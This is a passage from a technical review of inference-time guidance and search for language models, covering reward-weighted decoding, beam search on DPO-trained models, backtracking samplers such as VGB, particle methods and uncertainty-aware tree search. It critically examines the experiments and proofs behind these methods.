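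A small weight on the other scorer was enough to prevent this. At *w* = 0.25, the captions named as many real objects as the unguided ones and had half the rate of invented objects. The second scorer could detect an error that the first couldn't, so adding it was a more specific remedy than reducing guidance overall. This works only for errors that a developer has anticipated and can score.

The 2025 FaRMA paper tests several rating thresholds for CARDS, a competing method that writes the answer in stretches of several tokens and uses the threshold to decide which to accept. A higher threshold plays a similar role to a higher weight. On summaries, raising it from 1.04 to 8.5 increased the average rating from 1.68 to 2.60 and the generation time from 16 to 78 minutes. On dialogue, the rating rose from 1.68 to 2.81 as the threshold went from 0.865 to 4.25, then fell to 2.41 at 8.5. The fall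 is about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

The sweep measured only ratings and time, but other results in the paper raise doubts about the quality of the generated text. In the main dialogue comparison, CARDS had a higher average rating than FaRMA, 1.92 against 1.80. But ten replies from CARDS to the same prompt were nearly identical, with a word-sequence overlap of 0.86, compared with 0.29 for the unguided model. In one published sample, someone asks what can guide us to be morally good, and CARDS asks what "our" means and then describes a protein in HIV. The paper doesn't give this reply's rating, and one sample can't show how often such replies occur.

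### Beam search on a preference-trained model

Developers can also build the guidance into the base model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal result of this training satisfies

ln(trained probability) = ln(original probability) + (1/β)(reward + value after the token − value before it)

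where β sets how closely the trained model must stay to the original. This is the token-score rule with a guidance weight of 1/β. When the terms are added along an answer, the intermediate values cancel. The answer with the highest total probability under the trained model is therefore also the one with the best balance of reward and original probability. An ordinary beam search for probable text, which calls no scorer, then amounts to a search against the reward that the model absorbed in training.

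Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, using three values of β. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 posts with the preferred summaries in the data set. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10–15%. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate dropped, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

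Rafailov and colleagues interpret the long summaries as a sign of overoptimization. This interpretation fits the results, since a wider beam generally finds text to which the model assigns higher probability, and quality fell while the search optimized for probability. However, the equation holds only for ideal training. A real DPO model's probabilities also contain training errors and can be badly wrong for unusual text.

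Beam search may be partly responsible for the extra length. Every added token lowers the total probability of a text, so many implementations divide the log probability by the length to avoid favouring short answers. A long run of very predictable tokens then scores well, with or without preference training. Mañas and colleagues' baselines are consistent with this. On LLaVA-1.5 without preference training, beam search with 30 beams raised the average caption length from 90 to 102 and the share of captions mentioning an object absent from the image from 48.9% to 55.0%. Running the same beam widths on Pythia before and after DPO would isolate the effect of the learned reward.

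Rafailov and colleagues suggest having one model write the candidates and using the DPO model only to rank them, as the earlier method V-STaR does. They expect this to reduce the exploitation of errors but didn't test it. If the first model samples without guidance, the method is best-of-*n*.

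## How small value errors accumulate, and backtracking as a remedy

Token-by-token guidance applies the scorer at each step, so errors too small to matter at one token can add up over a long answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, by Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, analyses this build-up and proposes a decoding method that can erase tokens it has already written. The aim is to sample good answers in the right proportions rather than find the highest-rated one.

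### Exact sampling, one token at a time

The target is the base model's distribution over complete answers, reweighted by reward. Each answer's weight can be exp(*w* × *r*), as in the previous section, or 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. In the second case, sampling from the target is equivalent to sampling from the base model and discarding every unacceptable answer.

Generating answers and discarding the bad ones samples from the target distribution, but it can be very slow. If the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and the rules forbid c, only about one 32-letter text in 431,000 passes.

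Exact values avoid this waste. The value of an unfinished text is the average final weight over all the ways the base model might continue it. For the pencil problem, suppose the base model starts with 3 × 12 = 36 in 60% of attempts and then finishes correctly 90% of the time. It starts with 12 − 7 = 5 in the other 40% and then finishes correctly 10% of the time. The products are 0.54 and 0.04, so 93% of all correct answers start with 3 × 12 = 36. A sampler that multiplies each step's probability by its value, and draws in proportion to the results, also picks that step 93% of the time. The same rule works for every later token:

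target probability of a token = base-model probability × (value after the token / value before it)

Multiplying these terms along an answer cancels all the intermediate values and leaves the target, which is the answer's base-model probability times its final weight, divided by a constant. In the letter example, this sampler never writes c and takes only 32 steps.

### The effect of a 10% error

A real value model only approximates these values. In Rohatgi and colleagues' first example, the model overrates texts ending in *a* by a fixed percentage and rates all others exactly. If the error is 10%, the sampler picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, instead of 0.5. Over 400 letters, the target averages 200 *a*'s with a standard deviation of 10, while the sampler averages about 209.5.

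The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

| Length in letters | Distance with a 10% error | Distance with a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

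At first, the distance grows with the square root of the length, so cutting the error tenfold allows a text about 100 times as long at the same distance.

None of this reduces accuracy, because the sampler still never writes c, so every answer is acceptable even at a total variation distance of 0.98. That distance limits how much accuracy can differ between two distributions (a distance of 0.02 allows at most 2 points), but a large distance doesn't imply a loss. The sampler does lose variety. At 10,000 letters, it is about 85,000 times less likely than the target to write any given text with exactly 5,000 a's. That would matter to someone generating varied test data, but not to someone who wants one acceptable answer.

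### Ratings that arrive one step late

Value errors can also lower the reward. Suppose the base model writes the digits 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. With a guidance weight equal to the length of the text, each digit is a 1 with probability 0.73 under the target distribution. Suppose also that the value model rates every text with the exact value of that text without its last digit. Each rating is within a factor of 1.9 of the true value, but both candidates for the next digit get the same rating, so guidance has no effect and the average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73.

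A value model might not lower its score for an arithmetic slip until the next line uses the result. By then, token-by-token guidance has already selected the tokens that contain the mistake.

### Errors that do not accumulate

Whether errors accumulate depends on their size and on whether the ratings are consistent. Ratings are consistent if the rating of every text equals the average rating of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Even when consistent ratings are wrong, they are the exact values for some other target, and the sampler draws exactly from that target.

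Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every rating is within a factor *F* of the exact value, the distance between the two targets is at most √(2 ln *F*), which is 0.44 for *F* = 1.1 at any length. The distance reached 0.98 in the letter example, where the ratings were inconsistent. A text's own rating was either 10% too high or exactly right, while the ratings of its acceptable extensions were 5% too high on average.

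A value model trained on rollouts is not guaranteed to be consistent. Ratings calculated from the ratio of two language models' probabilities are consistent by construction, as long as the model in the denominator is the base model. The paper cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which such ratings seemed to guide token choice better than an explicit value model did. But developers often take the ratio from a pair of small models and apply it to a larger one, as described in the previous section. The denominator is then not the base model, so the ratings are no longer guaranteed to be consistent.

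### Why exact values can mislead beam search

These values average over what the base model would write next, which is the right quantity for sampling but can be the wrong one for maximizing. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with answers made of binary digits. Take answers of 20 digits, which the base model writes at random:

- An answer that starts with 1 earns a reward of about 0.002.
- An answer that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

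During the first ten digits, every opening that starts with 0 has a value of about 0.001, because the base model writes ten zeros in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. Every opening that starts with 1 has a value of about 0.002. After ten digits, there are 512 openings that start with 1, enough to fill any beam of width 512 or less. Beam search therefore drops every path to the best answers and returns an answer worth 0.002.

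A sampler that uses the same values starts with 0 a third of the time, and from there it always earns a reward of 1. The best of three such samples would be perfect 70% of the time.

If beam search rated each partial answer by the reward of its best possible ending, even a beam of width 1 would find the best answer. But averaging rollouts doesn't estimate that reward. The paper also notes that beam search finds higher rewards than sampling in some other cases.

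### A random walk that can erase tokens

The paper's remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), adds one option to token-by-token guidance. It starts with an empty text. At each move, it does nothing with probability one half. Otherwise, it adds a token or erases the last one, at random, with chances proportional to these weights:

- For adding a token, the weight is the token's base-model probability times the rating of the text with the token added.
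- For erasing the last token, the weight is the rating of the current text.

With exact values, the weights for adding each possible next token add up to the rating of the current text, so a move is equally likely to add or erase a token. If the current text has a rating of 0.6 but its extensions average only 0.1, a move erases the last token 86% of the time. In the example with late ratings, a move erases a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41%, so the late information still affects the digit it concerns.

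VGB can tolerate errors in the ratings of unfinished texts. Its walk moves between texts by adding or removing one token, so each text is linked to its one-token extensions. In the long run, the walk crosses each link equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the longer text's base-model probability times its rating. A complete answer has only one link, to the text one token shorter, so the walk visits complete answers in proportion to their base-model probability times their own rating. If that final rating is the true weight, the proportions match the target, and errors in the other ratings affect only how long the walk takes.

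The idea generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into nearly exact random samples of them. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) treats VGB as a special case of a random process that can rewind to earlier states.

### What the walk guarantees and what it costs

Let *H* be the number of units in an answer, which can be tokens or longer chunks of text. Suppose the ratings of complete answers are exact and every other rating is within a factor *F* of the exact value. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a walk whose number of moves grows roughly as *H*²*F*⁴ gets as close to the target as desired. Doubling *F* therefore makes the walk 16 times as long. If the walk stops on an unfinished text, the software has to run it again. The chance of stopping on a complete answer is at least 1/(8*FH*), so the total work grows roughly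 as *H*³. A variant that spends more time on complete answers would reduce this to *H*².

This takes a lot of computation for long texts. For 400 tokens, *H*² is 160,000, before constants and repeats, while ordinary guidance needs 400 steps. For an answer of ten reasoning steps, *H*² is only 100, so the method looks more practical when each move adds or erases a whole reasoning step. But the software then has to sample several candidate reasoning steps per move, because it can't list every possible one.

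The condition on complete answers limits what VGB can do about overoptimization. VGB corrects errors in the ratings of unfinished answers, but not errors in the final rating. A test suite or proof checker can rate complete answers exactly. If a learned reward model rates them instead, the walk settles on the base model's distribution reweighted by that reward model, including its mistakes.

The paper's second guarantee does not require exact final ratings, only ratings that are accurate on average over the texts that the target favours. However, the number of moves then grows as *H*⁵, and the guarantee is much weaker. For *H* = 10 and *F* = 1.1, at least 90% of the target's output consists of answers that VGB produces at most about 5,800 times less often than the target does. This factor grows in proportion to *H*, whereas with plain guidance it can grow exponentially.

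Ordinary training doesn't ensure even this average accuracy, because it measures errors on the base model's output. In one of the paper's counterexamples, answers consist of 20 random binary digits and earn a reward only if the first ten are 0. One ending earns far more than the rest, and the target gives half its probability to that answer. The value model is exact for the first ten digits but doesn't distinguish the best ending from the others. Its average error on the base model's output is below 0.1%, because the base model rarely starts with ten zeros. But without access to the true reward, no sampling method can identify the right one among the 1,024 possible endings.

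### The bracket experiment

Rohatgi and colleagues tested a practical version of VGB that stops the first time it completes an answer. The theory doesn't cover this shortcut, which can bias the results.

The main test was to complete a string so that its brackets were correctly nested. The base model was a small network trained mostly on square brackets, and the prompt contained only round ones, so just 2.8% of its completions were correct. A value model learned from 10,000 completions of the same prompt. Each method generated 3,000 completions. The table compares two simple ways of choosing each token from a set of sampled candidates.

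| Candidates per token | Highest-rated: correct (%) | Highest-rated: different correct answers | Drawn in proportion to rating: correct (%) | Drawn in proportion: different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.1 | 109 | 20.7 | 98 |
| 4 | 86.8 | 79 | 43.0 | 125 |
| 8 | 97.5 | 18 | 52.7 | 131 |
| 16 | 96.4 | 3 | 55.2 | 131 |
| 32 | 92.6 | 1 | 54.6 | 129 |

Choosing the highest-rated candidate was far more accurate than sampling in proportion to ratings, but it lost variety as the number of candidates grew. Its accuracy also fell by about 5 points when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32. The drop looks like exploitation of a rating error, but the result comes from one prompt and one value model, and the paper doesn't report the ratings of the chosen answers.

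VGB got 93.2% right, with 137 different correct answers, in an average of 393 moves. Choosing the highest-rated of eight candidates was more accurate and needed only 136 sampled tokens, so VGB's advantage was combining accuracy with variety. A version with momentum, which reverses direction less often, got 96.4% right with 120 different answers in 78 moves.

A second test used 12 prompts and compared the positions of opening brackets in each method's output with those in the target. This time the final ratings were exact, so every returned answer was correct. VGB was closer to the target than plain guidance on all 12 prompts, with an average error of 0.25 versus 0.39. The momentum version did no better than plain guidance.

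Repeatedly sampling whole answers until one is correct matches the target exactly, but it took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. VGB therefore saved only about a third of the work on these short answers. The saving should be larger for longer answers, because correct samples become rarer as length grows.

### Late ratings, test cases and a forbidden letter

Another test reproduced the problem of late ratings with a trained value model. Each answer had eight to ten groups of digits. The last digit of each group showed whether the number of 1s before it was odd or even, and an answer was acceptable only if all of these last digits were 0. Value models quickly learned to read the last digit but were slow to learn to predict it from the digits before it. Until they did, plain guidance had to guess, and it got ten groups right only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Except at the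 earliest stages of training, VGB found acceptable answers faster than plain guidance.

In a third experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, wrote test cases for a Python function. The final check was again exact, so both methods returned only valid test cases. VGB matched the target distribution of list lengths better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for plain guidance, a gap of about two standard errors. The methods were indistinguishable on the types of object in the lists and the share of distinct test cases. In a separate comparison of accuracy, VGB beat plain guidance when the value model used information from the whole text so far, but not when it used information from the last token alone.

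The last experiment used no trained value model. The task was to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", which the base model managed in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method blocks every token that contains the letter, which can push a sentence into odd wording. One published sample contains the misspelling "two hamburgars".

VGB instead rated each acceptable text α raised to the number of tokens still to write, where α is a constant the developer chooses. The odds of erasing a token rather than adding one are then α divided by the share of the base model's next-token probability that falls on tokens without "e". With α = 0.3, a move erases the last token a third of the time when that share is 60%, but 86% of the time when it is 5%. The walk therefore tends to back out of texts that the base model would probably continue with a forbidden word.

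GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent for α from 0.1 to 0.5. The paper plots the win rates but doesn't give the numbers. None of these experiments involved long mathematical reasoning, where most of the losses described earlier occurred.

### Sampling with particles

Particle methods also sample in proportion to ratings, but they run many unfinished answers in parallel and never backtrack. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the basic procedure. After each step, the software divides each answer's current rating by its previous one. It then draws as many survivors as there were answers, at random and in proportion to these ratios, so a promising answer may survive in several copies. The base model extends each survivor by one step.

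Suppose four answers were each rated 0.5 and are now rated 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. On average, the first gets about two copies and the second about one. The last survives about 21% of the time, whereas beam search with a width of 2 would always drop it.

Along any path, the product of the ratios is the final rating divided by the starting one, because the intermediate ratings cancel. With unlimited particles, errors in the intermediate ratings would therefore cancel. But when particles are limited, a correct path can lose all its copies after one low early rating, and the method cannot return to it.

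*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a PRM as the scorer and argues that the approach is robust to the PRM's errors, because sampling explores the typical range of well-rated answers, which is more likely to contain the correct answer than the single highest-rated answer is to be correct. Rohatgi and colleagues cite this work as evidence for sampling over maximizing, but leave open whether particle methods can match VGB's guarantees.

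Backtracking can also be used to search for the best answer rather than to match a target distribution. *Improving Test-Time Search for LLMs with Backtracking Against In-Context Value Verifiers* (Singh, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a PRM to predict the likelihood of success at each step and locate the step where a solution went wrong. This aims to save the computation that best-of-*n* uses to finish solutions that have already failed. VGB also uses ratings of unfinished answers to decide when to backtrack, but it decides at random and erases only one token or step at a time.

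## Search that accounts for the scorer's uncertainty

VGB and particle sampling guard against bad ratings by making every choice partly random. A more selective search would estimate how reliable each rating is and take precautions only where the scorer is likely to be wrong. It could give a doubtful rating less weight, rate the text again, or generate more continuations from that point.

### Missing training data and open outcomes

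Two unfinished answers can have the same average rating for different reasons. Suppose a developer trains four copies of a value model on the same data, each from a different random starting point. All four rate one unfinished answer to the pencil problem 0.5, and they rate another 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Each copy predicts that the base model will succeed about half the time from the first answer. Their ratings of the second differ because the training data contained too little similar text to determine the rating.

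Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, separate these two sources. For an answer that ends up either right or wrong, their formula amounts to

variance of the outcome = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

where p is the chance of success according to one copy of the scorer. The total is 0.25 for both answers, but it splits into 0.25 + 0 for the one on which the copies agree and 0.09 + 0.16 for the other. The average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in an unfinished answer. Better training can't remove it, but it shrinks as the base model writes more of the answer. The variance of p is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data and grows as the text becomes less like the scorer's training examples.

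*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) similarly separates uncertainty in the PRM from uncertainty about what the base model will do. It reports that correcting for both improved the ratings and the results of search on problems that combine text with other media. Guo, Tsai and Lin, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Metrics for LLM Target-Aware Search*, add uncertainty about the answer and about its correctness, and they question whether existing measures capture the kind of uncertainty that a given search needs.

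Other searches use the base model's uncertainty about the next token. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) branches only where that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of zero, it branches at every step, as beam search does. Branching less often can save computation, but the base model may be confident about a step that the scorer can't judge reliably.

### Thompson sampling over candidates

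The scaling-flaws study by Yu and colleagues attributed search's loss of its advantage to scorers that misrank candidates. To address this, Yu, Li and Wang proposed a value model that includes its uncertainty in each prediction, in another paper from February 2025. Their search selects candidates by Group Thompson sampling.

Ordinary Thompson sampling draws a random value for each option from the model's probability distribution for that option, then picks the option with the highest draw. A search that keeps several paths can repeat the draws until the beam is full. In the earlier beam-search example, a wrong step rated 0.82 displaced a correct one rated 0.80. If the ratings have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct step gets the higher draw 44% of the time, compared with 8% if the standard deviation is 0.01. Weighted random choice with a fixed temperature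 would give the correct step the same chance in both cases.

On GSM8K, the method reached 90.5% coverage at 16 samples, compared with 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search. If the evaluation used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the gap is about 62 problems, too many to attribute to chance. Both figures are for search methods, so they don't show whether search regained its lead over repeated sampling.

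They also don't show that the uncertainty estimates were accurate. Thompson sampling adds variety even if the estimates are poor, and near-random choice beat strict ranking in Yu and colleagues' earlier tests of single selections. Shuffling the uncertainty estimates between candidates and repeating the search would show how much of the gain depends on them.

Thompson sampling also loses one of its usual advantages here. In its standard use, such as deciding which advert to show, each choice produces a real result that improves the next estimate. A search over unfinished answers gets no feedback on whether a step was right, so exploring an uncertain branch doesn't correct the value model's estimate of it.

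### Rating the same step several times

Training many copies of a large PRM takes a lot of compute. Song and colleagues imitate the copies with dropout, which switches off a share of a network's internal units at random, here 7% to 10%. Developers normally use dropout only in training. If it stays on during rating, the same text gets a slightly different rating each time, and the spread of those ratings is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

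Song and colleagues tested whether the spread reveals unfamiliar text by pairing two PRMs with two base models and running beam search on 50 MATH problems, ten times per pair. They report a wider spread and lower accuracy when the base model's text differed from the PRM's training data. The accuracy result is weak evidence about the PRMs, because the base models also differ in ability. In one selection, the Math-Shepherd PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one (standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.03).

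Their basic method, H-UATS, handles each round of candidates as follows.

1. It rates every candidate seven times with dropout on and records the average and the variance.
2. It treats a candidate as uncertain if the variance exceeds 0.003. (The paper's formula applies this limit to the standard deviation, but its examples make sense only if the limit applies to the variance.)
3. It gives each uncertain candidate an optimistic score, its average plus 0.3 × √(2 ln t / K), where *t* is the step number and *K* is the number of ratings so far.
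4. If that score is no more than 0.04 below the best average among the other candidates, the candidate gets extra ratings. Higher optimistic scores earn more of them.
5. The software divides the next continuations among all candidates in proportion to exp(average / 0.2), a rule from an earlier method called REBASE.

A second version, A-UATS, adds a small network that adjusts the thresholds, temperatures and budgets at every step. Its inputs are the current ratings, their spread, the depth and the remaining budget. Song and colleagues first trained it to copy H-UATS, then used reinforcement learning on MATH training problems, with a reward for a correct answer and a small penalty for computation.

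Suppose the search reaches the steps rated 0.85 and 0.76 in its third round, and each rating is the average of seven passes. The wrong step, rated 0.85, has an optimistic score of 1.02, so it gets extra ratings. Its average has a standard error of about 0.07, so the extra ratings might show that 0.85 was too high by chance. If they confirm 0.85, the wrong step gets 61% of the continuations divided between the two steps. Song and colleagues describe high variance as a reason to lower a step's priority, but H-UATS's formulas don't do this.

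Correct steps with low ratings have the opposite problem. Song and colleagues present a correct fourth step, with a rating of 0.41 and a variance of 0.0048, as one that their method can rescue. The step qualifies for extra ratings only if the best reliable rival is at 0.64 or below. Its average rating is also already accurate to within about 0.03. Extra ratings remove the randomness that dropout adds, but they can't correct a PRM that consistently underrates unusual wording.

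### What the regret bound assumes

For a search that keeps one path for *T* steps, Song and colleagues prove two results about regret, the shortfall from always making the best choice.

The result for ordinary search assumes that each pool contains a candidate unlike the training data with probability ε. It also assumes that, when such a candidate is present, the search chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. Over *T* steps, the chance of success then falls by at least *T*ερΔ, which is 0.1 for ten steps with ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the minimum loss at each step adds up. The result can't hold for very long answers, since the chance of success can't fall below zero.

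The proof for the uncertainty-aware search assumes that the scorer gives each candidate *K* different ratings at step *t*. The search picks the candidate with the highest average rating plus √(2 ln t / K). If *K* grows in proportion to *t*, the loss grows no faster than ε√(*T* ln *T*), which is slower than *T*.

That guarantee requires the average rating over many versions of the scorer to equal true quality. This rules out consistent overrating, the kind of error a search exploits most easily. The optimism bonus also doesn't affect the ranking in the proof, because all candidates at a step have the same *K* and so get the same bonus. The proof shows only that averaging many unbiased ratings helps.

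The guarantee is also loose at practical lengths. With *K* = *t*, the main term over ten steps is about 14ε, which exceeds 1 and makes the guarantee uninformative when more than about 7% of pools contain unfamiliar text. H-UATS doesn't satisfy the condition on *K*, because it starts every candidate with seven ratings regardless of depth.

### Results with dropout

Song and colleagues tested five base models trained to follow instructions, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each model with each of three PRMs and used budgets of 4 to 256 candidate paths. On their hardware, writing one step took as long as 18 ratings, so they counted every 18 extra ratings as one written step in the budget. The table averages accuracy over all 15 combinations and all budgets.

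| Method | MATH, 500 problems (%) | AIME 2024, 30 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 64.1 | 10.6 |
| Beam search | 64.6 | 10.6 |
| REBASE | 65.7 | 12.2 |
| DVTS, several separate subtrees | 66.5 | 12.3 |
| DORA, budget split between lines of reasoning | 68.8 | 13.6 |
| H-UATS | 70.6 | 15.9 |
| A-UATS | 72.4 | 17.4 |

The paper reports an average of 73.7% for A-UATS on MATH, but the detailed results average 72.4%. A-UATS led in every combination on both sets of problems. H-UATS beat all the baselines on MATH in 14 of the 15 combinations, once by only 0.01 points. On AIME, the 3.8-point gap between A-UATS and DORA amounts to about one problem out of 30.

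These averages don't show how the results change as the budget grows. Song and colleagues plot accuracy at each budget and call their lead consistent, but they give numbers only for the averages.

Some of A-UATS's advantage over H-UATS comes from tuning on the test problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Math-Shepherd, Song and colleagues tried six sizes of control network on the 500 MATH problems. The best reached 86.5%, the same figure as in their main results. The other five averaged 85.4%, compared with 84.7% for H-UATS.

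They also removed the uncertainty estimates and ran both versions again. These are the accuracies on MATH, in percent.

| Base model and PRM | H-UATS without | H-UATS with | A-UATS without | A-UATS with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen PRM | 85.6 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd | 80.4 | 84.7 | 82.2 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math-Shepherd | 57.7 | 64.5 | 61.0 | 66.6 |

Uncertainty estimates improved H-UATS by 2.1 to 6.8 points. But the version without them used one rating per step, while the full version averaged at least seven. Averaging can improve a scorer even if the search ignores the spread of the ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing which ratings are doubtful. Comparing the full version with one that averages seven ratings but skips steps 2 to 4 would isolate it.

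### A separate predictor of the scorer's errors

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, also calls its method UATS. The method differs from Song and colleagues' in how it estimates uncertainty and how it uses the estimate.

PUM-guided search uses an additional network, the process uncertainty model (PUM), trained to predict where the process reward model's (PRM's) ratings of candidate steps are unreliable. The search writes more continuations from steps with high predicted uncertainty, whereas standard beam search writes the same number from every step it keeps. H-UATS instead spends extra computation on rating doubtful steps again.

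The PUM predicted unreliable ratings well on held-out data similar to its training data, but this did not improve the search. On instruction-tuned base models, PUM-guided search only matched standard beam search. On reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports that PUM-guided search consistently lowered performance as computation grew.

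### How a good estimate can fail to help

The paper suggests that the search leads the PUM out of distribution, just as it does the PRM. If so, a stronger search finds text that neither network saw in training, and the PUM's predictions become unreliable where they matter most to the search. Measuring the PUM's errors on the steps the search visited, at several budgets, would test this explanation directly.

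Two explanations that the paper does not give also fit the results. The first is that writing more continuations from a doubtful step gives the same PRM more candidates to misjudge. If the ratings of wrong candidates are much noisier than those of correct ones, as in the earlier example of unequal noise, this extra branching makes the selection worse, even when the PUM has identified the doubtful steps perfectly. If the noise were equal for all candidates, the same branching would help.

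The other explanation is that the PUM may mix the two kinds of uncertainty. If it learns from the gap between a rating and the final result, even a perfect value model that gives 0.5 to an evenly balanced step will be off by 0.5 every time, because the result is either 0 or 1. The PUM would then flag that step as strongly as one that the scorer misjudges. Extra continuations are reasonable for an evenly balanced step, since some will probably succeed and the scorer can identify them, but they do little for a step that the scorer misjudges.

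Dropout can miss errors because all the dropout versions come from the same trained PRM and can give similar wrong ratings. In Tiwari and colleagues' training experiment, for example, a PRM learned to accept sentences with no mathematical content. The dropout versions of such a PRM might rate these sentences with very little spread, and the search would then treat the ratings as reliable.

A better estimator may reduce these problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-Wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* introduces CoT Entropy, an estimator for generative reward models, and reports that it measures a PRM's uncertainty better than existing methods. But the PUM also did well on held-out solutions, so an estimator needs to be tested on text that a search has selected. Methods that subtract an uncertainty estimate from the rating, like the Atari correction described earlier, need the same test,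 because an overrated step still ranks first if its uncertainty estimate is too low.

### Whether the results conflict

Song and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't cover reasoning models. On instruction-tuned models, H-UATS beat beam search by 6.0 points on MATH, while the PUM-guided search only matched beam search. In the three combinations where Song and colleagues removed the uncertainty estimates, H-UATS still beat beam search by 1.5 to 2.5 points, probably because it spreads continuations over more candidates. DORA, which doesn't estimate the scorer's uncertainty, beat beam search by 4.2 points on average.

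The remaining gain came from a search that rates each step repeatedly, which can make the ratings more accurate. The PUM-guided search changes where the base model writes more text but doesn't change the PRM's ratings, so both results are plausible on instruction-tuned models. They would conflict if repeated rating helped only by identifying doubtful steps, which nobody has tested.

The losses on reasoning models may come more from the scorer than from the uncertainty estimate. Zhang, Gao and colleagues found in *Reasoning Is Not a Race* that PRM-guided beam search doesn't consistently beat methods without a PRM on long chains of reasoning. They trace this to the expected quality of the steps, which either peaks and then declines or declines throughout. They propose stopping the search at the peak, which they detect by comparing each PRM rating with nearby ones. Generating more continuations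 late in such a chain would use computation on steps that are getting worse.

Search can still help reasoning models. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) improved DeepSeek models' performance by guiding search with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces. The value model rates text token by token because separate steps are hard to define in long reasoning. This suggests that training a scorer on a large amount of suitable text may be more useful than estimating the errors of an unsuitable scorer. Comparing the two remedies would require running PUM-guided search and H-UATS on the same reasoning models and over the same range of budgets, once with an ordinary PRM and once with a value model like Wang and colleagues'.
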